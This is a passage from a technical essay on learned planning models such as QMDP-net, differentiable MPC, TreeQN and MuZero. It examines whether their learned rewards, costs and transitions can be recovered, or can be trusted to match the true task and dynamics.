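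Other parts of the network matched their names better. In the run that Karkus and colleagues plotted, the filter's belief was a reasonable estimate of the robot's position. Values were high near the goal, and rewards were positive at the goal and negative at obstacles. The learned rewards were still not the task's rewards, and Karkus and colleagues warn that they have to be interpreted together with the planner's transitions.

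Work on filters suggests why the two parts might need different transition models. *Differentiable Particle Filters* (2018) trained filters to estimate a simulated robot's position in mazes. A movement model trained separately learned the true amount of noise in the robot's movements. A model trained jointly with the rest of the filter overestimated the noise, but the filter tracked the robot better. Overestimating the noise makes a filter slower to rule out positions that may turn out to be right. *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (2020) found that training the parts separately first helped the movement and sensor models but not the estimates of noise.

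A filter can also learn a wrong model that compensates for a planner's weakness. In an example from Karkus and colleagues' 2019 study, a robot has to move right and then down without seeing where it is. Each attempt to move fails with a probability of 0.4, and going down too early leads into a puddle. The planner considers only the most likely position. With the true probabilities, it goes down after trying to move right once, when there is still a 40% chance that the robot hasn't moved. Joint training raised the model's failure probability above 0.5, so the planner kept trying to move right for longer. At 0.55, for example, it would try twice before going down, which reduces the real chance that the robot hasn't moved to 16%.

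In *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) train their planner's belief model on the hidden states that actually occurred, alongside the networks for actions and values. The belief model therefore has its own training target, which QMDP-net's filter lacks after the first step.

### A model fitted to its number of rounds

Karkus and colleagues also trained QMDP-net on 30 × 30 grids with K = 90 rounds of value iteration, then tested it on floor maps of real buildings. They kept the learned weights and changed only K.

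| Map | K = 90 | K = 180 | K = 450 | QMDP with the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 100 × 101 | 40.8% | 83.4% | 94.4% | 90.2% |
| Freiburg, 139 × 57 | 55.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 88.4% |
| Belgioioso, 151 × 35 | 60.0% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| MIT, 41 × 83 | 86.2% | 96.0% | 91.4% | 94.4% |

Map size explains most of the improvement. These maps are much larger than the training grids, so information about the goal takes more rounds to reach the robot. On the Intel map, successful runs with K = 450 took 108 steps on average, which is farther than 90 rounds can carry that information.

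With a true model, extra rounds bring the values closer to the correct ones. But Karkus and colleagues suggest that the learned model can overfit to the number of rounds used in training, so that too many rounds make it plan worse. The evidence for this is modest. If each figure comes from 500 trials, as in the main tests, the drop with extra rounds on the Freiburg map could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 96.0% to 91.4% on the MIT map probably isn't.

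The 2019 study shows the fit between model and planner more directly, in mazes where the robot knew its position. With 200 rounds, the robot reached the goal every time, whether the models were trained separately or jointly. With 25 rounds, it succeeded 59.0% of the time with separately trained models and 97.8% with jointly trained ones. The jointly trained transition model predicted that actions would move the robot further than they did, so 25 rounds could cover a longer path. In another version, where the transition weights were also the same in every cell, the model merged a turn and the following step into a single action.

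These predictions misdescribe a single move, although they help a planner that has too few rounds. Karkus and colleagues acknowledge that compensating in this way makes the models less reusable, but they consider this acceptable when no better structure is known.

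## Fitting a planner to a demonstrator: when costs and dynamics are recovered

Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-net to act well, so they could accept a false model. Other researchers fit a planner to a demonstrator's actions so that they can use the fitted cost to learn the demonstrator's objective and the fitted dynamics to learn how its surroundings respond. In most of these studies the demonstrator is a program, so the researchers can compare the fitted numbers with the true ones.

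### One push, several explanations

A robot is at a distance x from its target. A push u takes it to ax + bu, and the robot chooses the push that minimises

(ax + bu)² + ρu²

The first term is the cost of still being away from the target, and the second is the cost of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −ab / (b² + ρ) · x

In the steady model, with a = 1, b = 1 and ρ = 1, the robot pushes by −0.5x. It pushes by the same amount in the drifting model, with a = 1.5, b = 1 and ρ = 2. There, the robot's distance from the target grows by half at every step unless it pushes. This makes pushing more useful, but the penalty on effort is twice as large, and the two changes cancel. With b = 1, any a above 0.5 gives the same pushes if ρ = 2a − 1, so recorded pushes cannot show which model is right, however many there are.

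Suppose the steady model is right, and an engineer sets the effort cost to zero to make the robot faster. A planner with the steady model pushes by −x and reaches the target in one move. A planner with the drifting model pushes by −1.5x, so the robot overshoots the target by half its original distance.

The table shows which extra observations would help. It includes a strong-motor model, in which each push moves the robot twice as far.

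| | Steady | Drifting | Strong motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, ρ | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1, 2 | 1.5, 2, 2 |
| Push from x = 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Next state after that push | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Next state without a push | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First push when planning two moves | −1.2 | −1.67 | −1.17 |

Recording the next state distinguishes the steady model from the drifting one but not from the strong-motor one, because a demonstrator who always pushes by −0.5x reveals only a − 0.5b. To learn a and b separately, the observer has to see how the robot responds to a different push, or to none. Once a and b are known, the demonstrator's push determines ρ.

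A demonstrator with a deadline varies its push from the same position without outside help, because the push depends on how many moves are left. If the robot minimises the total cost of two moves, the steady model gives a push of −0.6x with two moves left and −0.5x with one left. An observer who also records the states sees the robot go from x to 0.4x on the first move and halve its remaining distance on the second. If the next state is ax + bu, where u is the push, then a − 0.6b = 0.4 and a − 0.5b = 0.5, and the only solution is a = b = 1.

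*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) proves a general version of this for continuous time and many dimensions. The ratio of push to state changes as the deadline approaches, and if it changes richly enough, recorded states and controls determine the true dynamics and cost weights. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the cost at the deadline relates to the cost along the way, and fixes the overall scale of the cost by convention. When the ratio barely changes, as it does far from a deadline, small measurement errors cause large errors in the recovered dynamics.

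### Learning a controller from an expert's controls

The trainable controller in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* applies only the first control of each plan, then observes the new state and plans again. The paper tests how well this controller can imitate an expert controller of the same kind.

The simplest test has linear dynamics, with three state variables and three control variables. The expert and the learner share a cost, control limits and a five-step planning horizon, and differ only in the 18 numbers that describe the dynamics. In four of eight runs from random starting points, the learner imitated the expert perfectly, and each time it also found the true dynamics. In the other four, training got stuck at a local minimum of the imitation loss, with dynamics far from the true ones.

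This is evidence of recovery, but the learner had the true cost, so the test does not cover the trade-off between dynamics and effort. The learner may also have had more information than the expert's controls. The paper describes the learner as using only controls, but the loss it gives for this test compares whole planned trajectories, which include states.

The harder tests compare four ways of training the controller on a pendulum and a cartpole (a cart that has to balance a pole).

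| Set-up | Given | Learned | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | Cost | Dynamics | Observed next states |
| Dynamics only | Cost | Dynamics | Expert's controls |
| Cost only | Dynamics | Cost | Expert's controls |
| Both | Neither | Cost and dynamics | Expert's controls |

The controllers that learned from the expert's controls nearly always imitated the expert much better than a recurrent network with no planner did. Learning the dynamics from controls alone, without observed states, worked about as well for imitation as system identification.

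The paper also states that its method recovered the expert's true cost and dynamics in many cases. However, its plots for these two tasks show only imitation losses, not errors in the masses, lengths or cost weights. The claim may well be true, but readers can't check it from these plots.

This recovery is plausible because the learner had little freedom. It started with the true equations of motion and had to find only three numbers for the pendulum (mass, length and gravity) or four for the cartpole (two masses, length and gravity). The cost was a weighted squared distance from a goal state, with unknown weights and an unknown goal. Even so, learning the weights and the goal at the same time was unstable, so the experimenters alternated between them every ten passes through the data.

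A known functional form prevents many of the cancellations possible in the one-step problem, where a higher effort cost cancels the drift at every x because both effects are proportional to x. The pull of gravity on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, so changing one cost weight is unlikely to cancel an error in gravity at all angles. The loss also compares the whole planned sequence of controls, and controls near the end of a plan provide different information from those at the start, as in the two-move example.

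Some of the numbers remain out of reach even so. In the textbook equation for a pendulum driven by a torque u, the angular acceleration is

(g/l) sin θ + u/(ml²)

If we double the length l and gravity g and divide the mass m by four, the motion stays the same. A learner with this equation could therefore recover the dynamics perfectly and still have the wrong mass. The overall scale of the cost weights is also undetermined, as it is for rewards.

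None of this applies to a controller whose cost and dynamics are both flexible neural networks, like the encoders in the earlier examples. The paper does not test that case. It notes that the training method requires the solver to converge, which it often fails to do with neural-network dynamics.

In a last test, the expert's pendulum was subject to friction and wind, which the learner's equations left out. System identification predicted the next state slightly better, but training on the expert's controls gave better imitation. Here, as in QMDP-net, the parameters that best describe the world are not the ones that lead to the best actions. The fitted mass, length or gravity presumably made up for some of the missing forces, so it would be a mistake to treat them as measurements.

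### Small imitation errors with the wrong parameters

*Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (East, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020) plots the parameter error alongside the imitation loss, and the two did not always decrease together.

In their first experiment, the learner had to find the four numbers in the transition matrix for a mass on a damped spring. It started with each number within 0.5 of its true value and trained only on controls. The imitation loss became small for all seven springs, with planning horizons of two, three and six steps. The learned dynamics usually came close to the true ones too. With a horizon of two steps, they were wrong for two of the springs, but the controllers still stabilised them.

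The second experiment instead gave the learner the exact dynamics of ten vehicles driving in a line and had it find 28 cost weights. Imitation generally improved with longer horizons, but the weights did not in general converge to the true ones. East and colleagues explain that a continuous family of cost weights leads to the same controls, so a large error in the weights doesn't necessarily mean that the learned cost is "incorrect". That is fair if the aim is to copy the driving, but someone who wants to know how the expert weighs spacing against effort, or to change that balance, can't rely on the learned weights.

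In *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming*, Jin, Mou and Pappas (2021) learned the cost weights, the physical parameters and the limits on states and controls together. They did this for a cartpole, a robot arm, a quadrotor and a landing rocket, with two demonstrations of each. The gap between the demonstrated and reproduced trajectories quickly fell to about zero. They conclude that all three parts were "successfully learned to reproduce the demonstrations". That wording is apt, because the curves they plot show only how well the controller reproduces behaviour. Their loss compares states as well as controls, which in the one-step problem would rule out the drifting model but not the strong-motor one.

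*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) learns the rewards and dynamics of a grid world together, and finds that the dynamics perform about as well as dynamics learned with the true rewards. This is a good result for the dynamics, but it doesn't show that the learned rewards were right.

*Differentiable Implicit Layers* (Look, Doneva and colleagues, 2020) trained the dynamics and the cost on separate targets. A neural network learned the cartpole's dynamics from random controls and the states that followed, and only the cost was learned by imitating the expert. Random controls are useful because they include pushes the expert would never choose. The resulting controller had an average cost of 13.7, compared with 14.6 for a network that simply copied the expert and 9.2 for the expert.

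Look and colleagues also write that they recover "true dynamics and cost" from controls alone in a simpler linear problem. But the learner in that experiment was given the true cost and adjusted only the transition matrix, which started close to its true value.

Recent work treats recovering costs and dynamics together as an open problem. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) describes the case where both dynamics and cost are unknown as "a more challenging frontier". *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) points out that doing nothing is the best policy whether the cost of a control a is a² or a⁴, so that policy can't distinguish the two costs. The paper therefore aims to find a cost under which the demonstrations are optimal as the data grow, and leaves to future research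 whether that cost is the true one.

### When the demonstrator plans badly

The demonstrators so far have planned correctly, but people often don't. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes good planning might conclude that the student prefers to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. To infer what the student wants, the observer also needs a model of how the student plans.

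Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward function and their planner. They treat a planner as any function that takes a reward function and outputs a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always output the observed policy. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do.

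One might hope to rule out such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward together, and they consider three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that ignores its reward and outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
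- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the greedy planner's rewards reversed in sign.

The greedy pair resembles the corridor planner with a discount of zero, whose reward map already contains the plan.

In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair. It also takes only a few lines to reverse the sign of the true reward and make the true planner minimise instead of maximise, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

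Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones because it must specify the strength of every human bias. They extend the result to simplicity measures that count running time. For the greedy pair and its reversal, the extension requires a planner that can read the program that computes the reward.

How much this matters depends partly on what counts as "a few lines". Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a programming language in which the true pair is the shortest, and they have to assume a "reasonable" language to exclude this. Their argument may also be too broad, because one can split the history of the physical world into laws and starting conditions in equally contrived ways, yet favoring simple explanations seems to work well in physics. But physicists can also set up new starting conditions and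 observe the results. The equivalent here would be to give a person a goal that the observer knows, which requires more than watching.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider inferring what a person wants from how the person decides. Suppose Alice calls in a poker game. She might want to win money and judge from the cards that her hand is better, or she might want her opponent Bob to win and judge from his manner that his hand is better. The two versions of Alice act alike, but one computes the chance of winning from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour, so reading her algorithm would reveal what she wants. They add that this works only if variables with names like "cards" and "win" mean what they seem to mean, which has yet to be established for the variables in a jointly trained planner.

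### Learning the bias along with the reward

Shah and colleagues tried to make the problem solvable with modest assumptions. They modeled the demonstrator with a value iteration network, which takes the walls of a grid and a reward map as input and outputs a policy. Training can set each entry of the reward map directly because no encoder produces it.

Both of their algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a demonstrator who maximises one reward everywhere looks the same as one who minimises its negative everywhere. Each algorithm therefore makes a further assumption.

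Algorithm 1 assumes that the experimenter knows the rewards in some tasks. It trains the network's weights on 7,000 such tasks, freezes them, and then adjusts the reward maps of 1,000 other tasks until the network reproduces the demonstrator's policies.

Algorithm 2 instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses that network to infer rewards. Finally, it trains the network's weights and the reward maps together on 8,000 tasks from the actual demonstrator.

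Shah and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators, one optimal and five biased. Two of the biased demonstrators overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions. To score an inferred reward map, Shah and colleagues gave it to an optimal planner and measured the true reward that planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum. This score shows whether the reward part still works outside the network that produced it.

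They also measured how often each fitted network predicted the demonstrator's actions after they had moved the walls but kept the rewards the same.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to plan noisily | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
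| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Joint training from scratch, which is Algorithm 2 without its first stage, gave the best predictions but almost worthless rewards. Someone who chose a method by its predictions, even on new layouts, would have picked this one, although its reward maps were useless to any other planner. The exact planner produced nearly perfect rewards, but its predictions were poor, partly because several actions are often equally good.

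The goals differed from grid to grid, but the jointly trained network had the same weights for all of them. Any information it used about a grid's goals was therefore almost certainly in that grid's reward map, in a form that only that network could use.

Shah and colleagues give the reversed reward as the reason joint training needs a good starting point. A value iteration network can represent this reversal because the sign of its reward weights is free. But reversal alone doesn't seem to explain the scores. An optimal planner with reversed rewards should seek out the worst squares and score far below zero. If some runs had found the right map and others its reverse, the scores would have varied between runs by much more than the 3.7 points reported. The maps seem to have encoded reward in a more complicated way, which nobody appears to have examined.

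Starting from an optimal planner prevented this failure by adding an assumption about the demonstrator that the data didn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann say any solution must add such an assumption. They call these assumptions normative and describe an early version of this work as "a promising first try".

Shah and colleagues found that learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but they judge that replacing an exact planner with a network lost more performance than learning the bias gained. The results support this judgment for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% even when the demonstrator was biased. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner sometimes failed badly, scoring only 8.7% with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, compared with 91.4% for Algorithm 1. On average, both algorithms scored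 higher than the exact planner.

A bias can make a reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can then infer which reward is larger, but only if they know, or correctly assume, that the person is optimistic.

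## TreeQN and MuZero: real rewards, free hidden states

The most direct way to keep other information out of a planner's reward part is to train it on the rewards the agent receives. Most planners fitted to a demonstrator's actions could not do this, because those actions contain no rewards. TreeQN and MuZero learn by playing games, where the agent does receive rewards, so their reward parts can be trained on them. Their hidden states usually have no target of their own, which limits what we can learn from a correct reward part.

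### A tree of imagined actions

*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network that estimates the Q-value of each action by looking a fixed number of actions ahead. An encoder turns the screen image into a hidden state, which is a list of 512 numbers in the Atari experiments. A transition model calculates the next hidden state for each action. One layer, shared by all actions, can represent changes that happen whatever the agent does, and a separate layer for each action adds that action's effect. Applying the transition model again to each new state produces a tree, which has 16 branches when there are four actions and the depth is two.

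The reward part predicts a reward for each action in each imagined state, and the value part estimates the reward still to come after the end of each branch. TreeQN combines these numbers, working back from the ends of the branches to the root. To let the gradient reach every branch, it takes an average over actions that gives more weight to higher Q-values, instead of taking the maximum as a value iteration network does.

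This average is lower than the maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 0, it is 0.73. A depth-two tree with the true rewards, transitions and values would therefore underestimate the Q-values. Training could correct this by making some of those parts wrong, as in QMDP-net.

The main loss compares each Q-value with the rewards the agent received over the next few steps, plus the highest Q-value in the state it then reached. In a tree of depth one, each Q-value is r + γV. Raising every predicted reward by 1 and lowering every value by 1/γ leaves all the Q-values unchanged, so this loss alone does not determine the predicted rewards.

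### The reward loss helped and the state loss did not

Farquhar and colleagues tested two extra losses. The reward loss is the squared difference between the rewards predicted along the branch the agent followed and the rewards it received. The state loss is the squared difference between an imagined hidden state and the encoder's output for the real state the agent later reached.

The TreeQN paper tested different weights for the reward and state losses in the game Seaquest. An intermediate weight on the reward loss raised the final score, but the state loss didn't help at any weight. All later experiments used a weight of 1 for the reward loss and 0 for the state loss. The paper's explanation is that the predicted reward is part of the Q-value and the received reward is part of its target, so reducing the reward loss also helps reduce the main loss. The state loss trains predictions of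 quantities that don't appear in the target. The test covered only one game and one form of state loss, so it doesn't show that all state losses are useless.

With the reward loss, TreeQN scored 9,302 in Seaquest at a depth of one and 8,241 at a depth of two, compared with 3,465 for the same learning method without a tree. Adding the second level made no consistent difference across nine Atari games. Much of the benefit may therefore come from splitting each Q-value into a reward and a next value, which does not require accurate planning over several steps.

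Farquhar and colleagues also inspected the trees. The values sometimes ranked sensible action sequences above poor ones, but the agent frequently did not follow its highest-scoring branch. If the rewards, transitions and values were exact, an agent in a predictable game would normally follow that branch, apart from ties and deliberate exploration. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that "the interpretability of learned trees is limited", because they had found no way to ground the model strongly without losing performance.

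### What MuZero trains against

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in, and exceeded the best previous average score across 57 Atari games. MuZero consists of three networks:

- the encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state;
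- the dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state;
- the prediction network takes a hidden state, and outputs a value and a probability for each action.

To choose a move, MuZero runs simulations that build a search tree of imagined states. Each simulation follows promising actions down the tree from the present state, adds one new state, and uses that state's predicted value to update the average values of the actions along the path. An action is promising if earlier simulations gave it a high value, or if the prediction network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. These probabilities are called the policy prior. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

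For training, MuZero encodes a situation from a recorded game and runs the dynamics network on the five actions that followed. At each step, the loss compares the outputs with these targets:

| Output | Target in Atari | Target in Go, chess and shogi |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward received | None |
| Value | Rewards over the next ten steps, plus the discounted value the search found after them | Final result of the game |
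| Action probabilities | Share of the search's visits to each action | Share of the search's visits to each action |
| Hidden state | None | None |

Only the rewards and the final results come entirely from the game. The other targets depend on searches that used the network itself.

In Atari, these targets remove most of the freedom that the earlier examples relied on. Each internal step stands for one real action, the discount is fixed at 0.997, and the predicted reward has to match the reward received. The alternative reward maps for the five-cell corridor would now have a positive loss, as would the predictron whose internal steps cover two moves.

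In board games, however, MuZero's reward output has no training target, because the only reward is the result at the end. When MuZero plays chess, information about winning is therefore in the value output, and the reward output can't be used to identify its goal.

Neither TreeQN nor MuZero has a training target for the transition from one hidden state to the next. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a mathematical study of MuZero's method in linear systems, calls this "implicit learning of latent dynamics", meaning that the network learns transitions only because predicting later costs, values and actions requires them. Schrittwieser and colleagues regard the lack of a target as an advantage because "the agent can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make planning most accurate.

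A model can be false even when its outputs are correct. This can happen even in the five-cell corridor, where entering or staying in E gives a reward of 1, the discount is 0.5 and the robot always moves right. In both D and E, the next reward is 1, the value is 2 and the robot moves right. Moving right from either cell leads to E, so the same three predictions remain correct. An encoder could therefore give D and E the same hidden state, and every loss would be zero. Recording some left moves would reveal the mistake, because moving left from D leads to a cell worth 1, while moving left from E leads to a cell worth 2.

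### One correct model or many

The merged model is correct for a robot that always moves right and wrong for others. Value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues defined in 2020, allows this because it requires a model to give the correct Bellman updates only for a chosen set of policies and functions. A Bellman update takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and returns the immediate reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states.

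Only the true model passes when the sets contain every policy and every function, because the updates then reveal all the rewards and transitions. If v is zero everywhere, the update returns only the reward. Changing v to 1 in a single state raises the update by the discount times the probability of moving to that state, so doing this for each state in turn gives all the transition probabilities.

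The choice of policies matters as much as the choice of functions. With several actions and known rewards, the upper bound that Grimm and colleagues put on the transition model's free dimensions is

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. With five cells and two moves, the single policy of always moving right leaves a bound of 25 even when k has its maximum value of 5, because no function can reveal anything about moves that the policy never makes. Adding the policy of always moving left reduces the bound to zero.

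In 2021, Grimm and colleagues introduced a weaker requirement called proper value equivalence, under which a model only has to give the right value function for each policy in a chosen set. In general, many models satisfy it, even when the set contains every policy.

Suppose a robot leaves a lobby, walks through a passage where it has no choices, and reaches a hall. It receives no reward on the way, and the discount is 0.5. If the hall is worth V, the passage is worth 0.5V and leaving the lobby is worth 0.25V, whatever the robot does later. In a false model, leaving the lobby could lead straight to the hall half the time, and otherwise to a dead end worth nothing. Leaving the lobby would then be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × V, which is also 0.25V.

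The false model gives the right values for every policy, but it would fail the 2020 definition, because a function that is 1 in the passage and 0 elsewhere has an update of 0.5 in the true model and 0 in the false one. The false model could also give wrong values if the rewards changed. For example, if walking through the passage gave an extra reward of 1, leaving the lobby would be worth 0.5 more, but the false model would still give it the old value.

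Grimm and colleagues found such models by training on a simulated building with four rooms. The more Bellman updates they allowed before requiring agreement, the larger the region the trained models spread over. In one model that satisfied the proper definition for all policies, the robot often moved diagonally, which the building did not allow. These errors balanced out, so the value of every policy was still correct.

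MuZero's training is stricter than proper value equivalence in one way, because it compares each predicted reward with the real reward at the same step. It would therefore penalize the false model of the lobby, which would predict rewards in the hall one step early. But it constrains values for far fewer policies. Grimm and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of MuZero's loss and under a smoothness assumption, that reducing the loss also reduces a bound on the value error for a single policy, the one that generated the data. Their guarantee that planning finds the best policy requires correct values for every deterministic policy. Adding a loss for the values of past policies slightly improved MuZero's median Atari score.

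### Imagined states drift away from encoded ones

MuZero can compute the hidden state for a time step either by encoding the real observation or by starting from an earlier hidden state and applying its transition model to the actions in between. No loss requires the two results to match.

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, compared them in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The real state is the car's position and speed. The hidden state had only four numbers, so they could plot most of its variation in three dimensions. The encoded states largely preserved the layout of positions and speeds, but stretched it so that states with similar values lay close together.

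A successful run was then plotted twice, once by encoding every observation and once by encoding only the first and predicting the later hidden states with the transition model. The predicted path lay in a completely different region from the encoded one. The same thing happened repeatedly in other runs.

The predictions may still have been right despite this drift, because training applies the reward, value and policy outputs to imagined states as well as encoded ones, so they can learn to work with both. De Vries and colleagues tested this by "blindfolding" agents, giving them a real observation only once every so many steps. All the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw one observation in ten, although training had imagined only three steps ahead. Each version was run only once, but the result suggests that much of the drift changed how the hidden state encoded the useful information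 without losing it, like the recodings in the corridor section.

Two extra losses reduced the drift. One pulled each imagined state towards the encoding of the real one, and the other trained a decoder to reconstruct the real observation from the imagined state. Both sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but neither helped reliably in CartPole, where the agent receives a reward at every step. With the first loss, one agent solved MountainCar even when it went 200 steps between observations.

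Only the decoder directly requires the hidden state to keep information about what the agent sees. The merged model of the corridor would pass the first test perfectly, because the imagined and encoded states for D and E would all be identical. But a decoder can't reconstruct two different pictures from the same hidden state, so its loss would push the encoder to separate the two cells.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) used decoders to look at imagined states in five games. The agents with decoders played about as well overall as those without. In 9 × 9 Go and in Gomoku, where the aim is to place five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate for a few moves but blurred after 20. In the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, the imagined sequences stayed close to the real ones for the five steps used in training, then diverged. Decoding was also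 worse for situations from early in training, which the final agent rarely met. Because the decoder's loss helped shape these hidden states, an ordinary MuZero's states may contain less information about the board or screen.

One Gomoku search tree included impossible positions, such as one with a stone placed on an occupied point. In another tree, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but the value output still correctly favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of a game.

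Searching also reduces some errors by averaging. In Go, the error in the average of 15 imagined values was much smaller than the error in a single value, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests the errors were mostly in the same direction. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but thousands of simulations per move made the agents worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

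### Unfamiliar policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero's reward predictions. They trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness and 20 on Breakout. For each sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total the real game would give. This comparison didn't use the value output, so any error had to come from the reward output or the hidden states it took as input.

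For an agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was ten in CartPole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Across all sequences of eight actions in CartPole and four in the other two tasks, the errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Each model was also most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

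He and colleagues next tested how well the models supported planning. They replaced the value output with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. They ran the search with the usual policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, usual prior |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Worked to some degree, but far less well than the true model | Better than the prior alone |
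| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

Besides saving time, the prior therefore leads the search to sequences whose rewards the model predicts more accurately, which He and colleagues confirmed in CartPole. They speculate that MuZero succeeds mainly because the model gives it a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less because planning with the model finds better ones.

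That may be too pessimistic for board games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it still matched AlphaZero's search using the true rules. In Atari, performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations. The Go result is strong evidence that the model was accurate on the moves the search explored, but the policy prior also helped select those moves.

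*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports a similar result for agents such as TD-MPC2, which also plans in a learned hidden state. Agents that earned high rewards did not necessarily predict future hidden states accurately. One explanation it offers is that the policy and value networks may compensate for errors in the transitions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also warns that a hidden state can support good control without being "semantically transparent".

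### Giving MuZero a new goal

None of these inspections changed a trained agent's goal, but they suggest why swapping one correct reward part for another might not be enough to change it.

First, the value output is still based on the old goal. Suppose MuZero has learned the corridor perfectly, and an engineer changes the reward output so that entering or staying in A gives 1 and everything else gives 0. The value output still gives 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 2 for cells A to E. If the robot in C looks one move ahead, left is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and right 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it goes right, towards E. If it looks two moves ahead, going left reaches A and is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.563, while going right is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so it goes left.

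In E, staying and moving left are now worth the same, and the robot would have to look four moves ahead to find that moving left is better. MuZero's search is unlikely to look that far to the left, because the old policy prior also favours moving right. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the policy output alone, with hardly any search, played Atari games well, so the policy holds a large part of what the agent has learned about its goal.

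Drift adds another difficulty because the search mostly applies the new reward part to imagined states, while an engineer would naturally train it on encoded observations, which come with known rewards. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 in every encoded state and becomes 1 after an imagined move to the left, and the original outputs all ignore it. The new reward part starts with a random weight of 0.3 on this number. While the number is 0, the weight doesn't affect the output and receives no gradient, so it stays at 0.3. During search, the reward predicted after each move to the left is then 0.3 too high, even though the new reward part made no errors on its training data.

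A new goal also calls for new actions, but the model is least accurate for actions the old policy rarely took, and the old prior would steer the search away from them. A search with a uniform prior would avoid that bias, but this kind of search failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout even with the original goal. In the Gomoku example, a new reward for white rows of five would count the row that White completed after losing.

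The engineer could retrain the value and policy outputs on imagined games with the new rewards, which would remove the old goal from both. But retraining them cannot restore a distinction that the hidden state has lost. If the new goal in the merged corridor model is to enter D, moving left should give a reward of 1 from E and 0 from D. The reward part receives the same input in both cells, so it has to output the same reward.

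## What data would fix the rewards and the transitions

A few recorded left moves would show that the merged corridor model, in which D and E share a hidden state, is wrong. More generally, several theorems establish which observations determine a reward function or a transition model. They differ mainly in what they assume the observer already knows.

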